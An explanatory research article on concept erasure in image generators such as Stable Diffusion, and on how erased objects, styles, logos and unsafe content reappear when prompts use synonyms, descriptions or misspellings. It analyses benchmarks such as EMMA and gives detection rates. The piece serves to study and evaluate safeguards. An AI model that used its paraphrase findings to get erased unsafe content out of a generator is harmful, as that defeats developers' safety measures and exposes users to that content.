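# Recovering concepts erased from image generators through synonyms, descriptions, misspellings and translations

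## How a prompt becomes a picture and what concept erasure changes

Concept erasure changes a trained image generator, or how it runs, so that it stops producing a chosen concept. The concept may be an object such as a dog, a named person, an artist's style or a type of content such as nudity. Developers usually specify the concept by its English name and usually test the result with the same name.

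People can ask for a dog without using the word "dog". An explicit prompt contains the target concept's usual name, while an implicit prompt calls for the concept without that name. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) found that most erasure methods do noticeably worse on implicit prompts. The reasons lie in how the generator turns words into a picture, which is traced below for the prompt "a photo of a dog".

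### From "a photo of a dog" to a dog

Most erasure experiments use Stable Diffusion, often version 1.4. It follows the latent diffusion design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) and has a text encoder, a denoising network called a U-Net, and a decoder. "Latent" means that the U-Net denoises a compressed version of the image, a small grid of numbers, which takes much less computation than working on pixels. The decoder then expands the grid into a full picture.

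The software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and adds a marker at the end. The text encoder turns these into a list of vectors, one per token. The rest of the model receives the text only as this list, called the prompt's embedding. The encoder mixes information between tokens, so a vector can reflect more than its own token. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" in a prompt with the vector for the end marker, and the model still produced a puppy. Information about a concept is therefore spread across the embedding, including in the vectors of tokens that don't name it.

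The picture starts as random noise. At each step, the U-Net uses the current grid and the embedding to predict which part of the grid is noise, and the software subtracts some of the predicted noise. After a fixed number of steps, commonly 50, the grid is clean enough to decode. The early steps set the rough layout, and the later ones fill in identity and detail.

Text and image meet in the U-Net's cross-attention layers. Rombach and colleagues give the operation as

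$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here Q holds one query vector for each position in the image, computed from the image features there, and d is the length of these vectors. K and V hold one key and one value for each token. Two learned matrices, W_K and W_V, produce them from the embedding. The layer compares each query with every key to get scores, the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and each position receives a weighted average of the values. In the dog prompt, the positions where the animal is forming put a large weight on "dog" and so receive much of its value. In an example from *A-STAR* (2023), maps of these weights for "cat" and "bird" cover the cat and the bird, as expected.

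The U-Net's other layers also matter for erasure. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared two similar images of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention's contribution depended on whether the prompt contained the word, while self-attention, in which image positions exchange information, contributed to the car's features either way.

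One more ingredient is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training, the developers blank out the text at random for some of the examples, so that the same network learns to denoise with a prompt and without one. At generation time the U-Net makes both predictions at every step, and the software exaggerates the difference:

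$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon(z_t,t)+\alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon(z_t,t)]$$

The symbol z_t is the noisy grid at step t, c is the embedding of "a photo of a dog", ε is the predicted noise and α is the guidance scale, a number above 1. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight w, where α = 1 + w.) Suppose that for one cell of the grid the prediction is 0.20 without text and 0.24 with text. At a typical scale of 7.5, the model uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. Guidance makes the picture follow the prompt much more closely. Flipping the sign of the bracketed term pushes the picture away from the prompt, and several erasure methods are built on this.

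### Why developers edit the model

A developer who wants no dogs could also filter the training data, block certain prompts, or screen the finished images.

Filtering a concept out of the training data means retraining the model. Stable Diffusion 2.0 tried this for explicit images, and training took 150,000 GPU-hours. When Gandikota and colleagues ran it on 4,703 test prompts, a nudity detector flagged 417 images, compared with 796 for version 1.4, so all that computation only about halved the number. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, start from the position that any artist should be able to opt out of a model at any time. Retraining a large model for each artist is impractical, but their edit takes about five minutes per concept.

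Filters are easy to add, but they sit outside the model. The first Stable Diffusion release came with a classifier that withheld unsafe images, and anyone running the public code could switch it off. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) tried prompts on a public website whose images the checker was known to withhold, and the site returned the images, apparently without restriction. Prompt filters depend on patterns listed in advance, as Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, so a prompt that matches none of those patterns gets through.

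Erasure is meant to avoid both problems, since it leaves no separate filter to remove and no word list to get around. Gandikota and colleagues wrote that even a user with the weights cannot circumvent their edit. The argument is sound for removable filters. It is much less clear that it holds for word lists, because an edit that responds only to the name "dog" has the same weakness as a filter that blocks only that name.

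### Six methods and the text each one starts from

ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), a method by Gandikota and colleagues, needs only a concept's name to erase it. It retrains part of the U-Net so that, given the name, the network predicts noise that leads the image away from the concept. The variant ESD-x changes the cross-attention layers and suits artists' styles. For objects and nudity, Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-u, which changes the other layers.

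Concept ablation (CA), from Kumari and colleagues, replaces the target concept with a broader "anchor" concept, for example Grumpy Cat with cat. ChatGPT writes 200 prompts about cats, the software changes "cat" to "Grumpy Cat", and training moves the model's predictions for the changed prompts towards its predictions for the originals. Kumari and colleagues tried training the cross-attention matrices alone, the whole U-Net, or the word embeddings.

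UCE, introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), edits W_K and W_V in less than a minute, without training. It solves an equation for new versions of both, so that the embedding of the target's name yields the keys and values of some other text (for an artist, the word "art") while protected concepts stay unchanged. If the name has several tokens, as "French Horn" does, the edit aligns only the last one.

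MACE also rewrites W_K and W_V, in two stages. Because of the puppy result, Lu and colleagues first remove the target's traces from the surrounding words. They then train a small add-on to the same matrices for each concept, to suppress attention to the target phrase in the region where the object would appear. The training text is the target phrase, such as "airplane", inside prompts that GPT-4 wrote.

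Receler leaves the original weights unchanged and inserts a small "eraser" network after every cross-attention layer. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2023) report in *Receler* that the eraser has 0.37% as many parameters as the U-Net. They train it on both the embedding of the concept's name and, in alternation, extra vectors learned to bring the concept back.

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the model's weights unchanged. At each denoising step, the U-Net makes a third prediction, conditioned on a written description of the unwanted content, and the software steers the image away from that prediction. Schramowski and colleagues used a list of broad harm categories as the description. Researchers who compare SLD with other methods replace the list with the name of an object or artist.

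All six methods date from 2022 to 2024 and were built for U-Net models. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) edit the newer generators Flux, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the autoregressive Infinity by replacing a narrow layer between the text encoder and the rest of the model. They note that most evaluations of training-based erasure still concern the older U-Net models. The older ideas remain in use. *Empty SPACE* (2026), for example, builds directly on UCE's equation. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) edits only the early layers of the text encoder and reports that the edited encoder also works in Flux.

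### How researchers score an erasure

Researchers nearly always test erasure the same way. They generate images from a fixed set of prompts with the edited model, then run a classifier or detector for the target concept on the images. The score is the share of images in which it detects the concept, so lower is better. They then repeat the test with other concepts to check for over-erasure, which is damage to concepts the model should have kept.

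| Method and source | Prompts for the target object | Images per target | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, Gandikota and colleagues | "an image of a [class name]" | 500 | ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier |
| CA, Kumari and colleagues | 10 prompts from ChatGPT | 200 | CLIP, choosing between target and anchor |
| UCE, Gandikota and colleagues | one prompt | 500 | ResNet-50 |
| MACE, Lu and colleagues | "a photo of the {class}", plus three synonyms | 200 per wording | CLIP |
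| Receler, Huang and colleagues | "A photo of {class}", plus 50 paraphrases | 150 per prompt type | GroundingDINO, an object detector |

According to Wei and colleagues' tally of earlier evaluations, the prompts used to test ESD, UCE and CA all name the concept explicitly. The evaluations of MACE and Receler went further, but their main test of erasure was still a template containing the concept's name. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard check as erasing a concept such as "dog", prompting for an image of a dog and looking at the result. Moon and colleagues object that real users write longer and more varied prompts, and their own benchmark has 16,000 prompts per concept. Erasure of unsafe content is usually tested without a template, using I2P, the set of 4,703 prompts behind the nudity counts above, which Schramowski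 and colleagues collected from real users.

By their own measure, the early results look good. ESD-u cut the average detection rate for ten object classes from 78.2% to 12.6%, and UCE cut it to 2.6%. Results varied widely by class. Under ESD-u, detection of French horns fell from 99.6% to 0.4%, but detection of churches fell only from 73.8% to 54.2%. ESD-u also reduced detection of the nine classes it was meant to leave alone, from 78.2% to 63.2% on average, while UCE caused no such drop.

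Judging erasure requires results from both the original model and the edited one. The base rate is how often the original model produces the concept from the same prompts. Dividing the edited model's rate by the base rate gives the retained share. For churches under ESD-u, the retained share is 54.2 / 73.8, or 73%, which hardly counts as erasure. The original model produced a recognisable cassette player in only 15.6% of images, so an edited model that produced one in 10% would seem well erased while keeping almost two thirds of the original ability.

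Detectors also make errors. Gandikota and colleagues noticed that ESD sometimes removed only a distinctive detail, such as the crosses on churches or the ribs of parachutes, and left the rest of the object in the picture. A classifier that depends on that detail could miss a church that any person would recognise. For characters and styles, where no ready-made classifier exists, Moon and colleagues use a vision-language model, which was correct about 83% of the time. Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little, and scores from different detectors are not comparable.

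An erasure method can also fail when the prompt uses the concept's own name. When Lu and colleagues tested CA on ten everyday classes for the MACE paper, CLIP still classified 98.3% of images as the erased class, against a base rate of 98.6%. CA's designers had aimed at narrower concepts, such as one particular cat, so the test was perhaps unfair. But if the name still produces the concept, a synonym that also produces it doesn't show that the erasure depends on wording.

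### What counts as recovery

Some ways of recovering an erased concept have little to do with language. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues used textual inversion, in which an optimiser with access to the model searches for a vector that reproduces the concept. Users could not type such a vector as a prompt. With textual inversion, detection of the erased objects rose from 4.4% with ordinary prompts to 71.2% for UCE, and from 3.6% to 65.9% for ESD-x. These results show that the edited models can still draw the objects, and they are evidence against the claim that users with the weights cannot undo the edit.

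Recovery by wording happens when someone writes a prompt that another person can read and understand, the edited generator runs it as it would any other, and the target concept appears. It requires no access to the weights and no optimised string of characters. The prompt may use a synonym, description, narrower term, misspelling or translation. A model shows under-erasure if it no longer produces the concept from its name but still produces it from some of these other wordings.

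Implicit prompts often work less well on the original model too, so the base rate needs particular care with them. In Lu and colleagues' tests for MACE, unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the right object in 98.6% of images when the prompt used the class name and in 83.6% when it used a synonym. For car synonyms, the rate was 75.9%. If an edited model still produced cars in 38% of images from those synonyms, its retained share would be about half.

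## Why an edit trained on one name leaves other wordings working

A developer who erases dogs from an image generator wants it to stop drawing them whatever the prompt, but the usual procedures train the model to change its output for only one text, the word "dog". How far the change carries over to "pooch" or "guide dog" depends on the weights that all prompts share and on where the text encoder places those phrases.

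### The ESD loss trains on a single text

In the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues begin with a goal about images. They want an edited model whose probability of producing an image x is

$$P_\theta(x)\propto\frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c_{\text{target}}\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here θ* is the original weights, θ is the edited weights and c_target is the embedding of the target's name. The denominator is the probability that the original model, in effect, assigns to the label "dog" given the image, so the more an image looks like a dog, the more its probability falls. The number η sets the strength of this reduction and is usually 1. The formula doesn't include the user's prompt, so a model that met this goal would produce fewer dogs whether the prompt was "dog", "pooch" or blank.

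To turn the goal into something trainable, Gandikota and colleagues use Bayes' rule to rewrite the label probability, take the gradient of the logarithm, and replace each gradient with a noise prediction. The loss that comes out, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives in full, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{ESD}=\mathbb{E}\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_{\text{target}},t)-\Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c_{\text{target}},t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,t)]\Big)\right\|_2^2$$

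The first term is the edited model's noise prediction given the name. The large brackets contain the training target, computed with a frozen copy of the original model. This target is the prediction without text, minus the change that the name would normally add. Training reduces the squared difference between the edited model's prediction and the target, averaged over noisy grids and time steps.

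In the earlier example, the prediction for one cell of the grid was 0.20 without text and 0.24 with "a photo of a dog". Suppose the bare name "dog" also gives 0.24. With η = 1, the training target is 0.20 − 0.04 = 0.16. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the original model used 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. If the edited model reaches the target and still predicts 0.20 without text, it uses 0.20 − 7.5 × 0.04 = −0.10, so the word "dog" now pushes the picture away from dogs.

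The goal covers every image the model might produce, but the loss covers only the model's predictions for one embedding. The noisy grids also come from the name, because the edited model generates them from c_target during training. Over the 1,000 updates that Gandikota and colleagues use, the edited model never receives "pooch". Its prediction for "pooch" could stay at 0.24 throughout without raising the loss.

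In practice, the prediction for "pooch" also changes somewhat, because every prompt passes through the same weights. How much it changes depends partly on which weights the developer trains. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-x, the cross-attention variant, the style disappeared from prompts with his name and other artists' styles were almost unchanged. ESD-u also removed aspects of the style from many other artists, so they recommend it for content that must be removed even when the prompt doesn't mention it. But ESD-u uses the same loss and the same single name, so it has a broader effect but doesn't target the meaning of "dog" any better. Xue, Moroshko and colleagues (2025), in *CRCE*, tried ESD-u on objects, saw heavy over-erasure and used ESD-x for their comparisons instead.

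### In UCE, the spread follows from the algebra

UCE involves no images and no noise predictions, only an equation for new versions of W_K and W_V. In the simplest case there is one erased text and no list of protected concepts:

$$\min_W\;\|Wc_{\text{target}}-v^*\|^2+r\,\|W-W_{\text{old}}\|^2$$

The vector v* is the output that the old matrix gives for the replacement text. The first term pulls the target's output towards v*, and the second, with weight r, discourages any change to the matrix as a whole. In the UCE paper, Gandikota and colleagues give the exact solution for any number of texts. With a single text it simplifies, for any embedding c, to

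$$Wc=W_{\text{old}}\,c+\frac{c\cdot c_{\text{target}}}{\|c_{\text{target}}\|^2+r}\,\big(v^*-W_{\text{old}}\,c_{\text{target}}\big)$$

Every embedding receives the correction designed for "dog", multiplied by a fraction. For "dog" itself, the fraction is close to 1 if r is small. For any other text, it depends on the inner product of that text's embedding and the one for "dog", which for vectors of equal length measures how nearly they point the same way. A synonym gets the full correction only if the text encoder places it in almost the same direction as "dog".

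The full version of UCE adds a term for each protected concept, so a developer could protect "cat". But in their object experiments, Gandikota and colleagues protected no concepts because they wanted to see how much the edit alone interfered with other objects.

With UCE, a developer can calculate the change in any key or value before making the edit, though this doesn't show how the image will change. ESD's spread has to be measured after training. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, the same kind of edit as UCE's applies to any architecture with linear cross-attention projections, so the dependence on inner products isn't limited to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Both methods are still used as baselines. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs ESD-x for 200 updates per step and UCE with a regularisation weight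 of 0.5.

### A simple model of how far an edit reaches

Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, proposed a general description of ESD, concept ablation and UCE. They used it to explain why combining several prompts can bring back an erased concept, but it applies equally well to a single paraphrase.

The model concerns guidance, meaning the push that a text adds to the noise prediction. Let g*(c) be the guidance that the original model gives for the text c, and g(c) the guidance after the edit. Let y₀ be the output that the edit's training prescribes for the target: the guidance for a replacement concept in concept ablation and UCE, or the target's own guidance reversed in ESD. Petsiuk and Saenko write the edited guidance as a mixture:

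$$g(c)=\lambda(c)\,y_0+(1-\lambda(c))\,g^*(c)$$

λ(c) is the degree of modification. At λ = 1 the replacement is complete, and at λ = 0 the text works as it did before. In this account, an ideal erasure has λ = 1 at the target and λ = 0 at every concept independent of it. To erase the meaning, an edit would also need λ = 1 at every other wording for the target.

They then suppose that λ falls with distance from the target:

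$$\lambda(c)=\exp\left(-\frac{|c-c_{\text{target}}|}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bars give the distance between the two embeddings, and σ² sets how quickly the effect fades with distance, so a larger value means a wider edit. Petsiuk and Saenko present the exponential form as a hypothesis. They reason that, as noted above, the loss fits the output only at the target, so the change should be strongest there and weaker further away. A diagram in their supplement squares the distance, which suggests that they attach little weight to the exact curve.

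The mixture is also a simplification. Guidance is a long list of numbers, and a single λ describes the edit exactly only if the edited guidance lies on the straight line between the original guidance and the replacement. Real edits need not meet this condition. The formula also omits the time step and the state of the picture, both of which affect the guidance. It is best read as a rough statement that edits are local, with closeness between wordings measured by the text encoder.

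### "Cat" lies closer to "dog" than "guide dog" does

That definition causes problems because the text encoder's distances often don't match human judgement. Stable Diffusion 1.4 takes its encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Xue and colleagues measured the distance from "dog" to 30 phrases in CLIP's space. Fifteen of the phrases refer to dogs, and fifteen name other animals that erasing "dog" should not affect. "Cat" is closer to "dog", at 0.419, than "guide dog" is, at 0.539.

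Putting these distances into Petsiuk and Saenko's formula shows what a local edit would do. Neither paper makes this calculation, and the values of σ² below are invented, so the results are an illustration, not a measurement of any model.

| Phrase | Should a dog erasure remove it? | Distance from "dog" | λ if σ² = 0.1 | λ if σ² = 0.5 | λ if σ² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pooch | yes | 0.408 | 0.017 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
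| puppy | yes | 0.419 | 0.015 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| cat | no | 0.419 | 0.015 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| pig | no | 0.466 | 0.009 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| wolf | no | 0.503 | 0.007 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| guide dog | yes | 0.539 | 0.005 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| hound | yes | 0.570 | 0.003 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

With σ² at 0.5, λ is about 0.43 for "cat" and 0.34 for "guide dog", so the edit affects cats, which it should preserve, more than guide dogs, which it should remove. Changing σ² doesn't help, because a narrow edit preserves cats but also guide dogs and hounds, while an edit wide enough to remove hounds does at least as much damage to cats, pigs and wolves. The result doesn't depend on the exponential either. Any rule under which the effect shrinks with distance affects "cat" more than "guide dog", and the UCE fraction gives the same order, since the cosine similarity with "dog" is 0.91 for "cat" and 0.85 for "guide dog".

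Eleven of the fifteen dog phrases are further from "dog" than "cat" is. A sphere around "dog" big enough to include "hound" also includes "cat", "pig", "wolf", "fox", "dingo" and "goat".

Under-erasure and over-erasure therefore arise together. If an edit's effect depends only on distance, a developer cannot remove every dog and keep every cat by making the edit stronger or weaker. Xue and colleagues conclude that the geometry of CLIP's space is the wrong guide to what an edit should remove, and their method instead uses lists of related phrases from a language model.

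The example is more reliable for "hound" than for "guide dog", which contains the word "dog" and is therefore an explicit prompt. Xue and colleagues' distances compare one vector per phrase, scaled to length one, whereas the U-Net receives one vector per token, including one for "dog". An edit to the cross-attention layers may well respond to that vector more strongly than the distance between whole phrases suggests.

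The share of pictures that still show a dog has to be measured from generated images, because λ is not a detection rate. At λ = 0.34, about two-thirds of the original guidance for "guide dog" remains. That could be enough to put a dog in nearly every picture, or it could be too little, particularly under ESD, where the replacement pushes away from dogs.

### How well locality holds up in experiments

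Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested locality on real edits. They chose 25 ImageNet classes in five groups of related things, such as five dog breeds and five musical instruments. They erased one class at a time by mapping it to an empty prompt, then generated 500 images of every class and measured how much the detection of each class fell.

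The damage was mostly local. Erasing "English springer" reduced detection of that breed to zero and sharply reduced detection of the other four breeds, while most vehicles, instruments and buildings were unchanged. This supports the general idea behind λ. It also counts against the most pessimistic reading of the training objective, that editing one name changes only that name. Nearby texts also lose some of their effect, including some the developer wanted to keep.

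Two other findings don't fit a model based on distance alone. First, erasing A could harm B more than erasing B harmed A, although the distance between them is the same in both directions. Second, Bui and colleagues found that "bell cote" (a small housing for church bells) and "oboe" got worse whichever class they erased, even when the target was Van Gogh or Taylor Swift. The original model had produced these two in only about 60% of images, against nearly 100% for the other classes. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile classes were "bell cote" and "projector". So the effect of an edit on a prompt depends partly on how well the model had learned the concept, and a rare description might stop working after an erasure because it barely worked before.

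Bui and colleagues' experiment shows that edits are local, but they judged closeness by meaning rather than measuring it in CLIP's space, so it doesn't show that CLIP distance is the right measure. They also tried mapping a class to its own synonym, for example "garbage truck" to "waste collection vehicle". Of all the replacements they tried, this disturbed the other classes least but was the worst at erasing the target. The original model evidently draws much the same thing for both phrases, so an edit has to change its response to both to stop it from drawing garbage trucks.

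Over-erasure grows as a developer adds targets to the edit. Bui and colleagues erased five of ten everyday classes at once. After erasure with UCE, the classifier no longer detected any of the five, but its average detection rate for the classes that should have stayed fell from 78.0% in the original model to 23.4%. With ESD, that rate was 41.2%, but the classifier still detected the erased classes in 4.5% of their images. Gandikota and colleagues found the same pattern with artists' names. Erasing 100 artists with UCE barely affected how well images matched ordinary captions (a CLIP score of 30.1, against 31.3 for the original), but erasing 500 cut the score to 21.1.

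### Steering away from dogs or making them unlikely

Which texts an edit affects is a separate question from whether the model can still draw a dog. As Rusanovsky (2025) points out in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, erasure methods define a concept by a text. A model that no longer responds to that text may still produce the concept some other way.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu and colleagues distinguish two mechanisms of erasure. In avoidance, the edit interferes with guidance, so the concept's name leads to a different picture, but the model can still draw the concept. In removal, the edit makes the model less likely to produce the concept even without a prompt. If the erased concept is dogs, guidance still points towards dogs, but the model can no longer draw them and produces something similar instead.

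In classifier-free guidance, avoidance changes the difference the prompt makes to the predicted noise. This difference depends on the embedding c, so it can vary with the wording. Removal changes the prediction made without text, which all prompts share. A thorough removal would therefore work even against paraphrases nobody had thought of, while avoidance works only for wordings whose guidance the edit has changed. ESD's derivation began with the goal of removal, lowering the probability of dog images in general, but its loss trains the prediction for one name, which is much closer to avoidance.

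To find out which had occurred, Lu and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed something else. In one test the unedited model carried out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the picture. In another the edited model did all the work, but the software added extra random noise after each step, so that the picture could wander further from its usual path. They tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles. Gradient ascent, the last method in the table, trains the model directly to make images of the target less likely. These are the detection rates in the preprint:

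| | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, ordinary generation | 4.4% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Target, after 5 steps by the original model | 42.7% | 37.8% | 32.5% | 1.1% |
| Target, after 10 steps by the original model | 62.1% | 54.8% | 36.9% | 3.2% |
| Target, with extra noise | 21.9% | 30.7% | 27.7% | 2.7% |
| Unrelated concepts, ordinary generation | 75.0% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 52.2% |

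For comparison, the unedited model scored 78.0% in the test with shared steps. UCE and both versions of ESD appear to erase the concept in ordinary generation, but all three readily finish a picture of it once another model has started it. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods avoid the concept rather than remove it. Gradient ascent comes much closer to removing it, but has a drawback, shown in the last row.

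The noise test somewhat favors recovery, because Lu and colleagues ran it several times per prompt, with different amounts of noise, and kept the image that best matched the target. The same selection applied to gradient ascent, so it can't explain the gap between the methods.

Lu and colleagues accept that the dichotomy is not absolute, and some methods do some of each. STEREO, for example, searches for prompts that revive the concept and then trains against them. It let only 3.2% through after 5 steps by the original model, but 21.2% after 10.

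### What a working paraphrase can and cannot show

Suppose an edited model draws no dogs from "dog" but draws them from "pooch" as often as the original did. The edited weights must then still contain what the model needs to draw a dog, and the guidance for "pooch" must still steer it towards drawing one. This test shows that the edit did not completely remove the concept, and it needs no special access or optimised input.

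A retained share near 100% is stronger evidence than recovery alone that the edit did not make dogs much less likely in general. If it had, every wording should have worked less well, including "pooch". This evidence isn't conclusive, because strong guidance might overcome a moderate fall in likelihood.

A retained share of 50% is harder to interpret. The edit may have redirected part of the guidance for "pooch", as the λ model predicts for a nearby text, or it may have left that guidance intact and made dogs less likely in general. Images from that one prompt can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict fewer dogs. Comparing several wordings helps a little, since a general loss of ability should lower the retained share for all of them, while a local edit should lower it much more for some than for others. Tests that hold the wording fixed, like those above, distinguish the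 two explanations more directly.

If "pooch" produces no dogs, that is only weak evidence that the model can no longer draw them. The original model may rarely have drawn a dog from that prompt, which its base rate would show, or the edit may have redirected "pooch" along with "dog" and left a third wording working. Lu and colleagues found cases in which even a computer search for a suitable input failed to bring back an erased church, but adding noise to the ordinary generation process succeeded.

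## Synonyms and descriptions that avoid the name

If an edit acts mainly on text close to the target's name, more of the concept should survive as prompts move away from that name. The EMMA benchmark, which Wei and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, can test this because its prompts for each concept range from the name alone to a detailed description that never uses it.

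### How EMMA tests an erasure

The benchmark covers 206 concepts in five domains: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and the seven categories of unsafe content in I2P. The objects are every class except "person" in COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

Wei and colleagues use five kinds of prompt. Two are explicit. One puts the name in a fixed template ("an image of" plus the object), and the other, which they call a prefix prompt, joins the name to another word without a space, as in "cutecat". The other three are implicit. A variant is a synonym, alias or nickname, such as "kitten" for cat. A short description is one sentence that avoids the name and its variants, and a long description adds detail. ChatGPT wrote the variants and descriptions. Its short description of an apple is "a commonly eaten fruit that has smooth skin and a central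 core with seeds", and its long one adds that the fruit comes in sweet and tart varieties and that people bake it into pies. Celebrities and styles have no variants, because proper names lack synonyms.

Each concept has ten prefix prompts, ten variants and five descriptions of each length. Each model generates 30 images per prompt, so the long descriptions of objects alone yield 11,850 images per model.

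A different classifier checks the images in each domain:

- **Objects:** ML-Decoder, which can label several objects in one picture.
- **Celebrities:** a face detector from the company GIPHY that covers 2,300 people.
- **Styles:** a classifier with 129 classes.
- **Logos:** the detector YOLOv11, which Wei and colleagues trained on the 30 brands.
- **Unsafe content:** NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for other inappropriate images, together with ML-Decoder.

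The benchmark compares five erasure methods. Concept ablation, ESD, UCE and MACE edit Stable Diffusion 1.4. The fifth, Forget-Me-Not (FMN), edits version 2.1 by training it to attend less to the target's name.

To check that the descriptions make sense to people, Wei and colleagues gave 94 of them to four native English speakers, who matched each description to one of five concepts. Two of the five looked similar to the right answer. The readers were right 91% of the time for short descriptions and 93% for long ones. They made no mistakes with objects or logos. Their accuracy was lower for styles (80%) and unsafe content (79% for short descriptions and 89% for long ones).

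### Objects: what survives after the base-rate correction

EMMA's main score, erasing ability, is the percentage of images in which the classifier does not detect the target, so higher is better. For objects, MACE scores 98.6 on prompts that name the target, 90.5 on variants, 76.4 on short descriptions and 70.5 on long ones. Across the same four prompt types, ESD falls from 89.7 to 82.1, 67.6 and 61.7. UCE starts lower, at 82.6, but falls less, to 80.1, 78.0 and 73.8.

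These scores need correcting for the base rate. On variants, even the unedited model scores 40.9, because it fails to draw the object in 40.9% of the images. In terms of EMMA's scores, the retained share is

$$\text{retained share}=\frac{100-S_{\text{edited}}}{100-S_{\text{original}}}$$

S is the erasing-ability score on the same kind of prompt. For MACE, the calculation is 1.4 / 94.3, or about 1.5%, on names and 29.5 / 76.8, or about 38%, on long descriptions. The table applies the correction to all five kinds of prompt. Wei and colleagues report the original model's scores but don't make this calculation.

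| Prompt | Original model draws the object | Still drawn after ESD (retained share) | Still drawn after UCE (retained share) | Still drawn after MACE (retained share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3% | 10.3% (11%) | 17.4% (18%) | 1.4% (1.5%) |
| Prefix | 76.1% | 9.0% (12%) | 13.2% (17%) | 2.2% (3%) |
| Variant | 59.1% | 17.9% (30%) | 19.9% (34%) | 9.5% (16%) |
| Short description | 70.7% | 32.4% (46%) | 22.0% (31%) | 23.6% (33%) |
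| Long description | 76.8% | 38.3% (50%) | 26.2% (34%) | 29.5% (38%) |

The correction matters most for variants. From names to variants, UCE's raw score falls by only 2.5 points, but its retained share nearly doubles. MACE's raw score falls by eight points, and its retained share rises about tenfold.

Concept ablation weakened the name slightly and did nothing to the variants, with a retained share of 89% on names and 100% on variants. Its raw scores are misleading because they rise from 16.5 on names to 40.6 on variants, which makes synonyms look easier to erase. FMN's retained share is about 100% for every kind of prompt, so it didn't erase objects at all. Neither result is much evidence about the effect of wording, since the name still works after both edits.

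The edits suppress prompts that join another word to the name, such as "cutecat", about as thoroughly as the bare name. These prompts also work less well than the bare name on the original model.

The ranking of the methods also changes with the kind of prompt. MACE is clearly best on names and variants, while UCE is slightly ahead on descriptions. The EMMA paper says ESD and UCE do best on implicit prompts for objects, but ESD scores below MACE on all three kinds of prompt in the paper's own results.

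For objects, Wei and colleagues' conclusion that current methods remove concepts only superficially is a little too strong. MACE eliminated 62% of the pictures that long descriptions of the target used to produce, but only 16% of those produced by naming similar objects that the model should have kept (from 94.5% of images to 79.4%). The gap is wider for UCE, at 66% against 9%. So the edits follow the meaning of a prompt to some extent. But fragility may explain part of the difference, because the original model was less reliable on descriptions than on names, and Bui and colleagues found that almost any edit damages concepts that a model draws unreliably.

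MACE removed 98.5% of the pictures produced from names but only 62% of those produced from long descriptions, so a general loss of the ability to draw the objects is unlikely to explain the difference. A general loss is more plausible for UCE, which kept between 17% and 34% of the pictures, depending on the type of prompt.

### How far to trust the object detector

ML-Decoder is less accurate on pictures from edited models. Wei and colleagues hand-labelled 50 images per method for each of four erased objects (bicycle, backpack, cat and fire hydrant). They measured agreement as the number of labels the classifier and the humans shared, divided by the number that either used. Agreement was 0.97 for the unedited model and averaged 0.68 for MACE, UCE and ESD. Two alternatives to ML-Decoder, one of them CLIP, did worse on the edited models.

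The drop is probably smaller than it looks. The unedited model's images came only from explicit prompts, while the edited models' images also came from implicit ones, so the prompts may account for some of the difference. The measure also counts a wrong label for any object in the picture, even when the classifier labels the target correctly.

False alarms are unlikely to explain MACE's 38%. When the prompt used the object's name, the classifier detected the target in only 1.4% of MACE's images, so its false-alarm rate there was at most 1.4%. Descriptions might produce more lookalikes, such as a round red fruit that isn't an apple, but false alarms would have to be about 20 times as common to account for all of the 29.5%. If an edit distorts an apple so much that the classifier misses it, the true retained share is higher than measured.

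### Styles, logos and unsafe content

The raw scores are even less informative where the original model rarely succeeds. For logos, MACE scores almost the same on names (89.8) and long descriptions (89.5), but the original model draws the right logo in 42.7% of images from the name and in only 15.8% from a long description. MACE's retained share is therefore 24% for names and 66% for long descriptions. The share rises from 23% to 68% for ESD and from 15% to 73% for UCE.

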